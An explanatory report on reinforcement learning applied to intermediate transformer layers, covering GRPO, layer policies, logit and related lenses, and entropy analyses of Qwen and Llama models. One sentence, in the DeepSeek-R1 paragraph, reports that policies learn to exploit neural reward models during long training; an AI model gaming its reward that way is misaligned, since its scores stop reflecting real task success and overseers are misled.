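# Reinforcement learning on intermediate transformer layers: effects on representations and final outputs

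## How a transformer predicts a token and how reinforcement learning changes it

Reinforcement learning on intermediate transformer layers trains a large language model by applying the reward to a prediction taken from partway through the network. Ordinarily, the reward applies to the final prediction, which the model uses to generate text. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an earlier prediction briefly, then continued with the ordinary method. Most of the direct evidence on the subject comes from their experiments, which used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

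### From token to prediction

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of some thousands of numbers. Every module in the network then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) credits to Elhage and colleagues (2021).

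Each layer consists of an attention module followed by a feed-forward network. At each position, attention reads the residual stream of that position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward network works only on the current position, so attention is the only way one token can affect what the model computes at another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions.

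Write H^l for the hidden state of layer l, meaning the value of the residual stream after that layer. Then

H^l = H^(l−1) + A^l + F^l

where A^l is the output of the attention module and F^l that of the feed-forward network. Each module works from a normalised copy of the stream. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, so that a stream that has grown over many additions does not swamp the next module. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Tan and colleagues trained, has 36 layers, which means that 72 additions separate the embedding H^0 from the last hidden state H^L.

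At the end the model normalises H^L once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, E_u, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P = softmax(LN(H^L) E_u^T)

with LN standing for the normalisation. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Double all three logits and the first token rises to 0.87, although the order has not changed. The size of the vector that enters the unembedding therefore matters as well as its direction, and the final normalisation is there to control it.

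Because the stream is a sum, one can cut it at any layer:

H^L = H^l + S

Here S is the sum of everything that the layers after l add. For layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, S includes 60 of the 72 additions. S depends on H^l, because the later modules take H^l as their input. If training changes the hidden state of layer 6, the final state changes both because H^6 is a term in the sum and because all thirty later layers now compute something different. Attention also spreads the change to later positions.

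Each module in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so a later module can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its negative. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore a little too strong in claiming that the additive form ensures that information is preserved and refined with depth. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) is more careful. It says that the features of layer 3 are still present in the sum at layer 30, but that the network can no longer pick them out separately, and that they are useful there only if they have survived every addition in between.

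### Policies, and how to measure them

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability, which for a language model is the next-token distribution P. The distribution from the last layer is the output policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's weights. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, and the reward is a number that scores it.

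The entropy of such a distribution, −Σ p log p summed over the vocabulary, measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For the three-token example it is 0.83 with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.10. KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it is not symmetric. From the example distribution to the uniform one it is 0.27, and in the other direction it is 0.31. The perplexity of a model on a text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text's tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a uniform choice among four tokens. A sharp rise in perplexity on sensible text is a sign that training has damaged the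 model.

One source of reward is a program that checks whether the answer is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did much to popularize this method. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution, and ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, went to answers in the right format, and neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, policies learn to exploit them during long training. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

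### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Training aims to raise the expected reward. A program that marks answers provides no derivative, so the method uses the fact that the gradient of the expected reward equals the average, over sampled answers, of the reward times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Shen and colleagues derive this identity from the definition of an expectation. In practice, the model samples answers, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely.

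Raw rewards make a noisy signal. What matters is whether an answer did better than the model usually does on that question, and the difference between the two is the advantage. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the usual level with a second network, typically about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, which does away with the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group as its own yardstick:

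A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Tan and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. If two of the eight are correct, two rewards are 1 and six are 0.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433 |
| Advantage of each correct answer | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| Advantage of each wrong answer | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

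The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the figures depend slightly on a convention. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation would give +1.62 and −0.54. The scale of the reward does not affect the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0 and gets the same advantages.

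When only the final answer is rewarded, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a paragraph that didn't help reach the answer, training also reinforces that paragraph. Training distinguishes the useful parts from the rest only over many samples.

GRPO does not apply these advantages without limit. For each token it forms the probability ratio

r = π_θ(token | question and text so far) / π_old(token | question and text so far)

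where π_old is the policy as it stood when it produced the answers. The objective to maximise is then the average, first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group, of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

The clip function holds r between 1−ε and 1+ε, and Tan and colleagues set ε to 0.2. They collected answers to 128 questions at a time and updated the model on 32 at a time. At the first update the old and new policies are identical, so every ratio is 1, but the ratios drift from the second update onward. Once a token from a good answer has become 20% more likely than it was, its gradient vanishes because raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. The same happens to a token from a bad answer once it has become 20% less likely. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum preserves its gradient, so training can still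 correct it. Clipping restrains the ratios but doesn't strictly bound them, because all tokens share the same weights and an update driven by one token can push another past its limit.

Clipping limits increases in probability more tightly for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* illustrates this with ε = 0.2, where a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its limit, 1.08, is above 1. *DAPO* reports that the entropy of the policy fell quickly under plain GRPO, until some groups consisted of nearly identical answers, and it raises the upper ε to 0.28 to leave room for unlikely tokens. Tan and colleagues kept 0.2 for both the upper and lower bounds.

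The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained policy and a frozen reference model. *DAPO* drops this penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Tan and colleagues also omit it, so their objective doesn't penalize the model's total distance from its starting point, and clipping limits only how far the model moves in each round.

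### When a group has nothing to teach

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each numerator and the standard deviation are then zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group, and both make the advantage zero. Every term in the objective is a multiple of the advantage, so the gradient is also zero and the eight answers do not change the model. A KL penalty would add a term that still pulls the model toward the reference model. The same happens when all eight answers are correct.

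This happens often. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight answers will all be wrong with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%. At a success rate of 1%, the probability is 92%. *DAPO* samples extra questions and keeps only those with both right and wrong answers. In its step-by-step comparison on the 2024 AIME, adding this filter to the other changes raised the score from 42 to 50. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter saves computation but doesn't help with hard questions, because it discards most of them and so shifts training toward problems of medium difficulty. This seems right, and it applies to any method that computes advantages from a fixed-size group. Changing which layer receives the reward does not create a training signal when all the answers score the same.

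### Two ways to score a model

Whether a sampled answer is correct depends partly on chance, so researchers test a model several times on each question. Avg@K is the share of K sampled answers to a question that are correct, averaged over all questions. A larger K makes the score less noisy but does not change its expected value. Tan and colleagues used K = 32 for the two AIME sets and K = 16 for their other mathematics tests.

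Pass@K counts a question as solved if at least one of K answers is correct. It can only rise with K. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it: generate n answers, with n at least K, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n−c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of K answers contains only wrong ones. With eight answers and two correct, Pass@1 is 0.25 and Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Tan and colleagues generated 300 answers per question and reported Pass@K for K up to 256.

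The two scores can differ widely. A model that always solves half of the questions and never the rest would have an Avg@K of 50%, and so would a model that solves every question half of the time. At K = 8, the first would still have a Pass@K of 50%, while the second would be above 99%. Chen and colleagues' code model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. They also explain that the higher figure depends on an oracle that has access to the tests and picks out the right answer. Pass@K is best read as a measure of what a model can solve given several tries, and Avg@K as the accuracy a user can expect from a single try.

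### How the reward reaches an early layer

The GRPO objective contains only the output policy. The weights of layer 6 still change, because the gradient passes backward through the network, but it reaches them from the far end. Differentiating H^L = H^l + S with respect to H^l at one position gives

∂H^L/∂H^l = I + ∂S/∂H^l

The identity matrix I represents the direct path along the residual stream, and the second term represents the path through all the later layers. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore adjusts an early layer according to its effect on the last layer's distribution, which depends on how the later layers use its output. The objective does not measure whether the early hidden state would favour the right token if it were multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix. That multiplication, followed by a softmax, gives a distribution over the same vocabulary. This report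 examines what happens to the early layer and to the final answers when the reward acts on that distribution directly.

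## How a policy is defined from an intermediate layer

Every hidden state in a transformer has the same number of dimensions, so the unembedding matrix can multiply any of them. Tan and colleagues use this to define a policy for each layer:

π^l = softmax(H^l E_u^T)

The internal layer policy of layer l is the next-token distribution computed from the hidden state leaving that layer. The paper's code copies this hidden state, passes the copy through the model's own output matrix and applies softmax. For layer 6 of Qwen3-4B, this gives the distribution after 12 of the model's 72 additions to the residual stream.

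The same operation works on the output of a single module:

π^l_ATTN = softmax(A^l E_u^T)

π^l_FFN = softmax(F^l E_u^T)

A layer policy reflects the embedding and everything the modules have added up to layer l, while an internal modular policy reflects only one module's addition. Qwen3-4B has 36 layer policies and 72 modular policies. Tan and colleagues train only layer policies. They use the modular ones to study how entropy changes with depth, and this guides their choice of layer to train.

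The last layer's policy, π^L, generally differs from the output policy because the model normalises H^L before the final multiplication, and the definition of π^l leaves out that step.

### In what sense it is a policy

π^l fits the definition of a policy, since it gives every token a probability after any stretch of text. Someone could stop the network at layer l, sample a token from π^l, append it to the text and repeat. The shortened network would then be a language model in its own right, though perhaps a very bad one.

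Tan and colleagues describe π^l as samplable in this sense, but they do not sample from it. During training, they sample all the answers from the output policy π_θ and use π^l only to compute the probability that layer l gives to each token in them. The reward therefore measures how well π_θ did. If a token is likely under π^l but unlikely under π_θ, it will rarely appear in an answer, so training will rarely test whether it would have been a good choice.

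The model does not use π^l to compute its output. Layer l+1 receives the vector H^l, not the distribution computed from it, so in this respect π^l is a measurement of the hidden state. Training π^l can still affect the output because it changes H^l or E_u, and the model uses both. Other researchers have built policies whose actions are changes to the hidden state, which reach the later layers directly.

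### Why the modular policies do not average to the output

It is tempting to picture the modular policies as votes, with the output policy as their average. The arithmetic is different. Because the residual stream is a sum, the scores add:

H^L E_u^T = H^0 E_u^T + Σ A^i E_u^T + Σ F^i E_u^T

Softmax then exponentiates the total, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. If we ignore the final normalisation, the combined probabilities are therefore proportional to the product of the separate ones. Suppose two modules write to the stream and the vocabulary has three tokens.

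| | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First module | 3, 2, 0 | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 |
| Second module | 0, 2, 3 | 0.035, 0.260, 0.705 |
| Average of the two distributions | | 0.370, 0.260, 0.370 |
| Softmax of the summed scores | 3, 4, 3 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |

The average ranks the middle token last, while the model would rank it first. Neither module gives its highest score to that token, but each gives a very low score to one of the other tokens.

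The final normalisation then divides the summed vector by its root mean square. If that value is 2, the scores shrink to 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the probability of the middle token falls from 0.58 to 0.45. Because the divisor depends on all the modules together, no single module accounts for a fixed share of the output.

A modular policy can also be misleading about what its module does. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, a feed-forward network might nearly rule out one wrong token by lowering its score by 5 and leaving the other two scores unchanged. Its modular policy would be about 0.003, 0.498 and 0.498, which looks like indecision between the two remaining tokens.

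The same arithmetic applies to the split H^L = H^l + S. Without the normalisation, the final distribution is proportional to π^l times softmax(S E_u^T). Tan and colleagues take the split as a reason to think that aligning π^l may help align the output policy. This isn't guaranteed, because S depends on H^l and may change in a way that cancels the improvement.

### Earlier ways of reading a hidden state

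Interpretability researchers were reading intermediate layers through the vocabulary well before Tan and colleagues trained them. The simplest method is the logit lens, which Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

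softmax(LN(H^l) E_u^T)

The logit lens formula differs from that of π^l only in the normalisation. Tan and colleagues also say that the logit lens is for reading off discrete tokens, whereas they work with a distribution, and that their version is trainable. These two differences are in how people have used the methods. The logit lens also produces a full distribution before anyone picks the top token, and gradients pass through it just as well. Tan and colleagues trained a normalised version of their own policy for comparison, which amounts to training the logit lens.

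The logit lens can work because all the layers add to one running sum, so a direction that raises a token's score at the end may already do so earlier. But a network doesn't have to use the same directions throughout. It could store its predictions in rotated coordinates and rotate them back in the last layer, which would leave its output unchanged but make the lens give nonsense at earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. They warn that even where the lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently.

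Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix M_l and adds a constant vector b_l before applying the normalisation and the unembedding. Training adjusts M_l and b_l so that the resulting distribution matches the model's final one as closely as possible, while the model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues tested it on language models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens. Tan and colleagues instead train the model and read its layers without a learned translation.

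Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the translation from the network's derivatives. The derivative of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier one is I + ∂S/∂H^l. The logit lens uses only the identity matrix I and ignores the second term, the effect that passes through the later layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes both terms, as well as the effect on later positions in the text, which travels through attention. This derivative is different for every prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to obtain one matrix J_l per layer.

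| Reading | Formula | Where the translation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Internal layer policy | softmax(H^l E_u^T) | none |
| Logit lens | softmax(LN(H^l) E_u^T) | none |
| Tuned lens | softmax(LN(H^l M_l + b_l) E_u^T) | trained to match the final distribution |
| J-lens | softmax(LN(H^l J_l^T) E_u^T) | average derivative of the final hidden state |

The tuned lens estimates which token the model will output from a given hidden state, while the J-lens estimates which tokens that state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a prompt that required the model to think of Mars to reach the answer "red". From 38% of the way through the network, the tuned lens gave "red" as its top token. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and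 "red" in the upper layers, but it produced only fragments of words before about 58% of the way through.

On ordinary text, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the model's next token at every depth and the J-lens was the worst. But the J-lens directions mattered more to the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues removed from the hidden state the direction that each lens assigned to an unstated intermediate concept, such as Mars. On problems that needed several steps, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions.

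The results for the early layers make it harder to treat π^6 as an existing prediction of the next token. In the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted better than the logit lens there, but almost all of its advantage came from the vector b_l, which is the same for every input. Layer 6 of Qwen3-4B is only 17% of the way through that model, but Qwen3-4B is a different and probably much smaller model, so the boundary may lie elsewhere. If its early layers are similar, training π^6 mostly creates a next-token prediction rather than refining an existing one.

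The vocabulary also limits these readings. A basic J-lens reading can show the concept of blackmail only through the fragment "black", because "blackmail" is not a single token. This is a drawback when describing the concepts a model represents, but not when defining a policy, because the model's actions are single tokens.

### What leaving out the normalisation changes

The simplest effect is on confidence. If a hidden state gives the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example, changing its length but not its direction changes the scores by the same factor as the length.

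| Length of the hidden state | Scores | Probabilities | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 1.10 |
| × 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| × 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.04 |

The first distribution is nearly uniform, and the last puts almost all its probability on one token. Root mean square normalisation divides the hidden state by the square root of the average of its squared entries. Making the vector five times longer also makes the divisor five times larger, so the two changes cancel and all three hidden states would give identical distributions.

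An unnormalised reading can therefore be flat either because the hidden state favours no particular token or because it has a small norm. The second is a serious possibility in early layers, where few modules have added to the hidden state. The entropy of π^l does not distinguish between these causes, which matters for the patterns across models that Tan and colleagues draw from it.

Normalisation in Qwen and Llama models also multiplies each dimension by a learned weight after dividing by the root mean square, and these weights can change the ranking of tokens. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 2) and two tokens have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in E_u. Without normalisation, the tokens score 3 and 2, so the first ranks higher. If the learned weights are 0.5 and 1, the scores become 1.5 and 2, both divided by the same root mean square, so the second ranks higher. Leaving out normalisation can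 therefore change which token is most probable at a layer, as well as how probable it is.

At the last layer, the model's actual next-token distribution is known. The logit lens reproduces it exactly because it performs the same operations as the model, but π^L does not. Suppose the normalised scores are 2, 1 and 0, the last hidden state has a root mean square of 5, and all the learned weights equal 1. The model then samples its most likely token about two-thirds of the time, and its distribution has an entropy of 0.83 nats. π^L has an entropy of only 0.04 nats, which would wrongly indicate that the model is nearly certain.

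### Whether the unnormalised version trains better

Tan and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the normalisation. The first is that including it made the entropy curves less stable and harder to interpret. This is weak evidence that the unnormalised reading is more accurate. If the hidden state grows steadily in magnitude with depth, that alone may make the unnormalised entropy fall steadily. A smooth curve would then reflect that growth more than any gradual narrowing of the prediction.

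Their second reason is that it trains better. They ran Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO), their schedule of brief early-layer training followed by ordinary GRPO, with and without normalisation in the early-layer policy. The table compares the results with their scores for GRPO alone. AMC23 comes from another American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems. Scores are average percentages of correct answers.

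| Model and method | AMC23 | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone | 76.88 | 82.41 | 32.19 | 28.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, BuPO with normalisation | 80.08 | 84.80 | 32.29 | 30.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, BuPO without normalisation | 81.09 | 84.90 | 36.88 | 31.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO alone | 85.94 | 88.05 | 49.48 | 33.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, BuPO with normalisation | 86.41 | 87.40 | 47.81 | 34.21 |
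| Qwen3-8B, BuPO without normalisation | 89.22 | 87.76 | 54.06 | 34.38 |

The version without normalisation scored higher in all eight comparisons. On both models, about two thirds of the total difference comes from AIME24, a test with only 30 questions, where the gaps are 4.6 and 6.3 points. When Tan and colleagues repeated GRPO and standard BuPO on these models with three random seeds, the standard deviation on AIME24 was at most 1.4 points. If the normalised version varies about as little, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. The differences on MATH500, at 0.1 and 0.4 points, could easily be noise.

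Averaged over the four tests, BuPO without normalisation beats GRPO by 3.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.1 on Qwen3-8B. With normalisation, it beats GRPO by only 1.7 points on Qwen3-4B and falls 0.3 points below it on Qwen3-8B. So about half of the improvement on Qwen3-4B, and all of it on Qwen3-8B, depends on leaving out a step that the model performs before it predicts a token. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that an early layer improves because training teaches it to make the model's own kind of prediction sooner.

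One possible explanation is that the gradient can change the length of H^l only when there is no normalisation. With normalisation, length has no effect on the probabilities, so the gradient can only change the vector's direction. Without it, lengthening H^l makes a token that the layer already favours more likely, and shortening it makes a low-ranked one more likely, as the scaling example shows. Length also matters further up the network. The next module normalises its input, so it computes the same output from a longer H^l, but that output makes up a smaller part of the running sum.

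This mechanism is a guess that the ablation cannot confirm. Normalisation applies learned weights as well as the division, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The versions with and without normalisation may also learn at different speeds, so the same number of early-layer steps could train one more than the other.

Tan and colleagues go further and cite their experiments with BuPO as evidence that the unnormalised policy is a robust tool for interpreting a model's reasoning. The benchmark scores cannot support that claim, because they show only that the unnormalised policy was the better training target for two Qwen models, and a target can be useful even if it describes the untrained model badly. Establishing that the policy describes the model well would require tests like those of Gurnee and colleagues, who changed the hidden state along the directions that a lens identified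 and checked whether the output changed accordingly.

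## What the entropy of each layer's policy shows

Tan and colleagues measured the entropy of every layer's policy, which they call internal policy entropy, in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. They used the results to choose which layer to train.

Tan and colleagues had each model answer problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They computed the entropy of each layer's policy at every generated token, then averaged over all the tokens to get one number per layer. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen3's, this average can range from 0 to ln 150,000, or 11.9 nats. The analysis took 209 seconds for Qwen3-4B, compared with 13.2 hours for the reinforcement learning.

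The average entropy hides much variation between tokens, because most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict and a few determine the direction of the argument. Each model's entropy is also measured on its own answers, so two models may differ partly because their texts differ. Tan and colleagues report that the patterns stay stable on other tasks, such as question answering, so this is less of a concern.

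### Where each family converges

Tan and colleagues report that in all these models, entropy is high in the early layers and close to zero at the top. They describe the early layers as exploring the space of solutions and the top layers as settling on a prediction. The near-zero values at the top warrant some caution, because π^L can look far more certain than the model is.

The model families differ in where entropy falls. Llama's entropy collapses only in the last three layers, while Qwen3's declines gradually through the network. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base loses most of its entropy in the middle layers.

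Further training barely changed these curves. Qwen3-4B has similar curves to its base version, and the OctoThinker models, which other researchers made by continuing the pre-training of Llama 3.2, still have curves like Llama's. Tan and colleagues infer that architecture and initial pre-training determine the pattern. We can't tell from their comparison which of the two matters, because the model families differ in both.

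### Entropy change and the boundary layer

To study single modules, Tan and colleagues subtract the entropy of a module's input from the entropy of its output. Write Ent(x) for the entropy of softmax(x E_u^T). The entropy change of the feed-forward network in layer l is then

ΔFFN = Ent(F^l) − Ent(LN(H^(l−1) + A^l))

For attention, the output is A^l and the input is LN(H^(l−1)). In Qwen3-4B the feed-forward values fall into three stages.

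| Layers | Feed-forward entropy change | Interpretation by Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | positive | exploration of more possibilities |
| 7–26 | near zero | integration of stored knowledge |
| 27–36 | negative | convergence on a prediction |

Llama's feed-forward networks show a weak positive entropy change in almost every layer and converge only in the last. In DeepSeek-Math's, the change is consistently negative, especially in the middle layers. The entropy change in attention is positive throughout Qwen3, negative throughout the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B and weakly positive in Llama, so it doesn't follow model family the way the feed-forward pattern does.

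BuPO first trains the boundary layer, which Tan and colleagues define as the last layer whose feed-forward network has a positive entropy change. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 36 layers each, this is layer 6. In the OctoThinker models it is much closer to the output. The paper lists it as layer 27 of 28 for the smaller model and 31 of 32 for the larger in the training set-up, but as 26 and 30 in the results table, perhaps because one of the two counts starts at zero. The ablations discussed later test whether the boundary layer is the best one to train.

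The rule's definition also lacks a cutoff, which it needs. Twenty layers of Qwen3-4B have a change near zero. If the change at layer 20 were slightly above zero, the rule taken literally would make layer 20 the boundary unless a later layer also had a positive change.

### High entropy after reinforcement learning

*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry in models that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning. The team collected 120 reasoning traces per model, about a million tokens, and applied the output matrix to every layer's hidden states to get token probabilities. Entropy stayed high through the early and intermediate layers and dropped sharply in the last few. In the final layer, the most likely token typically had more than 90% of the probability.

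They conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the final distribution but leaves a "latent entropy reservoir" in the intermediate layers, where the model has not yet committed to one line of reasoning. This would explain why sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the final distribution, no longer helped recent reasoning models solve more problems. The evidence that training leaves this entropy in place is thin, because they show the intermediate layers of trained models without comparing one model before and after training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, also does not fit the curve. Its entropy falls sharply in the early layers, then rises a little and fluctuates, and rises again at the last layer.

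Their method, Latent Exploration Decoding, uses the intermediate readings to choose tokens. It takes the few most likely tokens in the final layer and looks up their probabilities in the layers just below. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the final layer, and 0.1 and 0.3 in the layer below, which spreads the rest over other tokens. Adding the layers gives 0.9 and 0.5, which rescale to 0.64 and 0.36. The method computes a running sum from the final layer down to each depth and keeps the one with the highest entropy. It samples from that sum with a probability of one minus the top token's final-layer probability, here 20%, and otherwise samples from the final layer as usual.

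The gains are small. The method raised average accuracy by 0.67 points and Pass@16 by 0.92 on three recent reasoning models, and by 0.61 and 1.03 across all five models tested. The team also used the method to generate answers during GRPO training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Under ordinary decoding, the trained model scored 43.1% on about 750 test problems, compared with 42.0% for one trained with ordinary sampling, a difference of about eight problems.

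The uncertainty in upper intermediate layers seems to contain some usable information about alternatives, but the same may not be true near the bottom. The default version of the method reads only the last eight layers, and on Qwen3-4B-Thinking the benefit levelled off at twelve. Without the restriction to the final layer's candidates, the model went into endless loops and the team stopped the run. So even in the upper layers, much of the probability is spread over tokens that aren't useful.

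### Short vectors look uncertain

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying different actions to find which ones earn a reward. BuPO does not sample tokens from layer 6, so high entropy there cannot by itself cause exploration. A weaker claim would be that the layer has not yet narrowed down the candidate tokens, but its policy might look flat for at least two other reasons.

The entropy depends partly on the length, or norm, of the hidden state. As the earlier scaling example showed, an unnormalised reading of a short vector is nearly uniform whatever direction the vector points in. Hidden states tend to grow with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in GPT2-XL rises by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. In some models from the research group EleutherAI,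 the norm fell over part of the network. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, observed rapid growth in a more recent model, Llama 3.1 70B, and similar results in Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The first token of a text can distort such measurements. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that this token's norm spikes 310-fold at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Tan and colleagues average only over generated tokens, so the spike does not directly affect their entropy curves.

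A rough calculation shows how much growth in length could do on its own. Suppose that the scores of 150,000 tokens follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For σ well below 4.9, the entropy is approximately

ln 150,000 − σ²/2

σ grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state. If σ starts at 0.6 and the hidden state's direction never changes, the entropy falls as follows.

| Length of the hidden state | σ | Entropy in nats | Equally likely tokens with the same entropy |
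|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 125,000 |
| × 2 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 73,000 |
| × 3 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 30,000 |
| × 4 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 8,400 |
| × 5 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1,700 |

At GPT2-XL's growth rate, entropy would fall through almost this whole range over 36 layers, with about half of the fall in the last seven or eight. The plot would show a plateau followed by a late convergence, even though every layer ranked the tokens in the same order. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, and real directions do change, so the calculation does not show how much of the measured fall is due to length.

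### Early layers may not be predicting the next token

An early layer may instead store its information in directions that the unembedding matrix does not map to the relevant tokens. Its policy would then be flat or favour irrelevant tokens, even if the information was definite.

Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues measured how much probability each layer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking gives to the final layer's top candidates. The early layers gave them almost none. This could happen even if a layer's vector pointed in the right direction, because a short vector produces a nearly uniform distribution over the 150,000 tokens, which gives any two of them almost no probability. Applying the final normalisation raised the figures, so vector length, or the normalisation's learned weights, probably accounts for part of the effect.

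Comparing rankings avoids the problem, since changing a vector's length doesn't change the order of the tokens. Csordás and colleagues compared the logit lens's top five tokens at each layer of Llama 3.1 70B with the output's top five. The overlap began to rise sharply only around the middle of the network. In earlier layers, the lens mostly ranks the wrong tokens highest, which vector length cannot explain. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' results for the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

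Layer 6 of Qwen3-4B is therefore more plausibly described as "not yet a prediction" than as "exploring". The evidence is indirect, because the ranking test used a much larger Llama model.

### A mismatch in the feed-forward measure

Tan and colleagues introduce entropy change to separate a module's own behaviour from the effects of normalisation and the residual stream. The formula does not achieve this because it compares a normalised input with an unnormalised output.

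In a hypothetical example, a feed-forward network's output points in the same direction as its normalised input, and the input gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Length of output relative to input | Output scores | Output entropy | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.02 | +0.19 |
| × 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| × 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.44 | −0.39 |

Tan and colleagues' interpretation would class the first network as exploring, the second as integrating and the third as converging, although they differ only in the length of the output. The baseline on the input side also varies between layers, because each layer's normalisation has its own learned weights. *LayerRoPE* (2026) shows that the size of these weights varies with depth in LLaMA-2 7B.

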